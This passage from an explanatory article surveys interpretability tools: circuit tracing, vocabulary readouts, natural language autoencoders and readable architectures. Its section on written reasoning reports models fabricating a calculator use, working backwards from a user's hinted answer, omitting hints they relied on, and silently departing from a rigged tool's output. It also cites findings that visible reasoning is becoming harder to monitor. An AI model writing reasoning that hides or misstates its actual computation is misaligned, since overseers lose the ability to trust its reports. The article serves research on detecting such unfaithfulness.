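A probe needs labelled examples, however, so researchers can only use it to look for properties they have already thought of, whereas a dictionary can suggest ones they had not considered.

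### Tracing an answer through the network

Neither tool shows how one feature leads to another. Circuit tracing, the method that Ameisen and colleagues introduced, attempts this for one prompt at a time. Besides attention, each transformer layer has a block of neurons that processes every token separately. The method replaces these blocks:

1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that predicts the output of every neuron block from a few active features. A feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
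2. For the chosen prompt, they keep the model's attention weights fixed and add a correction wherever the transcoder's prediction is off. The rebuilt network then gives exactly the original output.
3. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. It equals the first feature's activity times a fixed weight, so the effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input.
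4. They draw these effects as a graph, remove the weak ones, and group related features by hand.
5. They change the features in the original model and check whether the results match the graph.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. These two groups, the Texas features and the capital-naming features, together activate features that promote saying "Austin".

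The model might instead have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. To find out, the researchers suppressed or replaced groups of features.

| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives words that are not capitals |
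| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a matching prompt about Oakland. The answer "Sacramento" is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. Changes in other features are weaker evidence, because the technique holds part of the network fixed during the intervention, so some effects match the graph automatically.

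The experiment resembles replacing a role in the "dollar of Mexico" example, except that the algebra in that example gives the result in advance. In the experiment, the researchers had to choose how strongly to activate the new features, and they sometimes had to activate them more strongly for places that were not US states. The two-step explanation is also incomplete, because the graph contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin as well as the route through Texas.

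### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave what they judged to be satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes.

Even the largest transcoders miss part of what the neurons compute. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features for a small 18-layer model had an error of 11.5%. When its features replaced that model's neurons without any corrections, the most likely next token stayed the same for only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, where the model's confidence was above 80%.

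In a graph, the corrections appear as error nodes, which affect later features but have no readable cause. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the prompt rather than to an error node. One representative graph from the 18-layer model scored 0.61. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) proposes a different way of choosing the active features, and its best design averaged 0.617 on 100 prompts, so more than a third of the influence still came from error nodes. A more lenient measure, which gives credit for partly explained steps, was 0.902.

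The method also holds attention weights fixed, so its graphs don't explain why the model attended to one part of the prompt rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but not to the fact that 1945 was correct, because the model had made that choice through attention. In vector symbolic terms, the graph showed which filler the model retrieved but not how it selected the role. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention weights by pairs of interacting features.

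The rebuilt network can also reach the right output in a different way from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both networks, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, an outside test, confirmed that the method finds real structure but also reported hints that it may break a mechanism into different parts.

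Circuit tracing therefore does best on the causal test, where researchers can check individual steps in the original model. It does much worse on completeness, and the labels still depend on human interpretation.

### Using the model's vocabulary as a codebook

Two methods from 2026 avoid labelling features by hand. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July, gives each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary its own direction in the hidden state. The researchers measured how small changes at each layer affect the final hidden states, for the current token and later ones, and averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J for each layer. With W as the matrix that the model uses to turn its final hidden state into word scores, the readout for a hidden state h is

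word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The label on a direction is therefore the word it tends to make the model produce.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout from its middle layers included "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the hidden states, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. McCoy and colleagues' edits worked more often, but they needed a parser for each task, whereas the codebook used here comes from the model's vocabulary.

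A symbol can be easy to decode and still have no effect on a particular task. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its hidden states. When they asked it to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" was readable in both cases, so researchers have to run the causal test separately for each kind of task.

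The readout can also miss information the model is using. When it continued fixed-width text, the model broke lines in about the right place even though no character count appeared in the readout. The count appeared only when a question required it. Concepts that take more than one token are harder to find because the basic codebook has one direction per token.

These directions account for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states, yet they have a large effect on reasoning. For another set of 90 questions, the researchers built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the codebook, then split it in two. The part made of codebook directions held about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from affecting the codebook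 part. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is complete, because the small part it misses could determine the answer.

The other method translates hidden states into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a hidden state and another to rebuild the state from the description. The descriptions preserved 60% to 80% of the variance.

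In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a traced graph independently supported this.

The descriptions are the easiest of these readouts to understand, but they often contain false details, so a reader has to check the details against other evidence. One description of a text about Korean historical records included a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Broad themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred over several tokens. The researchers also changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and converted that change into an edit to the hidden state. The edit altered the rhyme about half the time.

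### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering. This text, called a chain of thought, can be read without a codebook. It can affect the answer directly, because the model processes it as input when producing later tokens. But the model may rely on information that it does not write down, or write down steps that it does not use.

Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to compare the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote with the computation it performed. In one problem the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the resulting graph showed it using the square root of 64, as its text implied. In another it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

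A third prompt asked for five times that cosine and included a user's suggestion that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, a false suggestion did not change the final answer. The third answer looks like an ordinary calculation, so a reader could detect the problem only by checking the cosine or changing the suggestion.

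Such omissions are common when a prompt contains a hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) inserted hints into multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched to the suggested answer, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning with its internal computation by building a small traced graph for selected sentences of the reasoning. The check cannot cover any computation that these graphs leave out.

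Models can also do several steps without writing any of them down. Claude Opus 4.5 answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly, and the vocabulary readout showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee through their visible reasoning.

### Networks built to be readable

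Some researchers change the transformer itself so that its parts are easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). The sparsest had about one nonzero weight in 1,000, so each neuron had few connections to follow. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for interpretability tools, offers a public viewer for one of these models.

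One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal as a key to find the opening mark and the second as the value to copy. The key works like a role and the value like its filler, but training produced this arrangement without a codebook.

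The researchers tested such circuits by fixing every other part of the model at its average activity. The circuits could still do their tasks, and performance fell when the researchers disabled the circuits and left the rest of the model intact. This is strong evidence that the circuits are causal and nearly complete, at least for simple tasks with known answers. The circuits were also about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. But the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping larger sparse models readable.

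A less demanding method is to add a concept layer, which makes a network express its hidden state through units with assigned meanings before it produces an output. Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, has about 33,000 concepts learned from labelled data, about 100,000 that it found during training, and a remainder for whatever those concepts don't capture. Each word's score is the sum of contributions from these parts, so changing a concept's activity changes the scores by a known amount.

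Guide Labs reports that concepts account for more than 84% of the contribution to the model's predictions on new text, and that the model performs comparably to others trained on two to seven times as much data. This suggests that the concept layer reduces ability modestly at 8 billion parameters, but the leading models are far more capable, and nobody has shown how much a concept layer would reduce ability at their scale.

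The causal guarantee covers only the last step, from concepts to words. The layers before it are an ordinary transformer, so inspecting the concepts does not reveal why they became active. The concepts found during training also need labels, like the features of a sparse autoencoder. Even a labelled unit can carry extra information in its exact value. If the model learned to use 0.71 and 0.73 to distinguish two situations, a reader would see the same concept in both and miss the difference.
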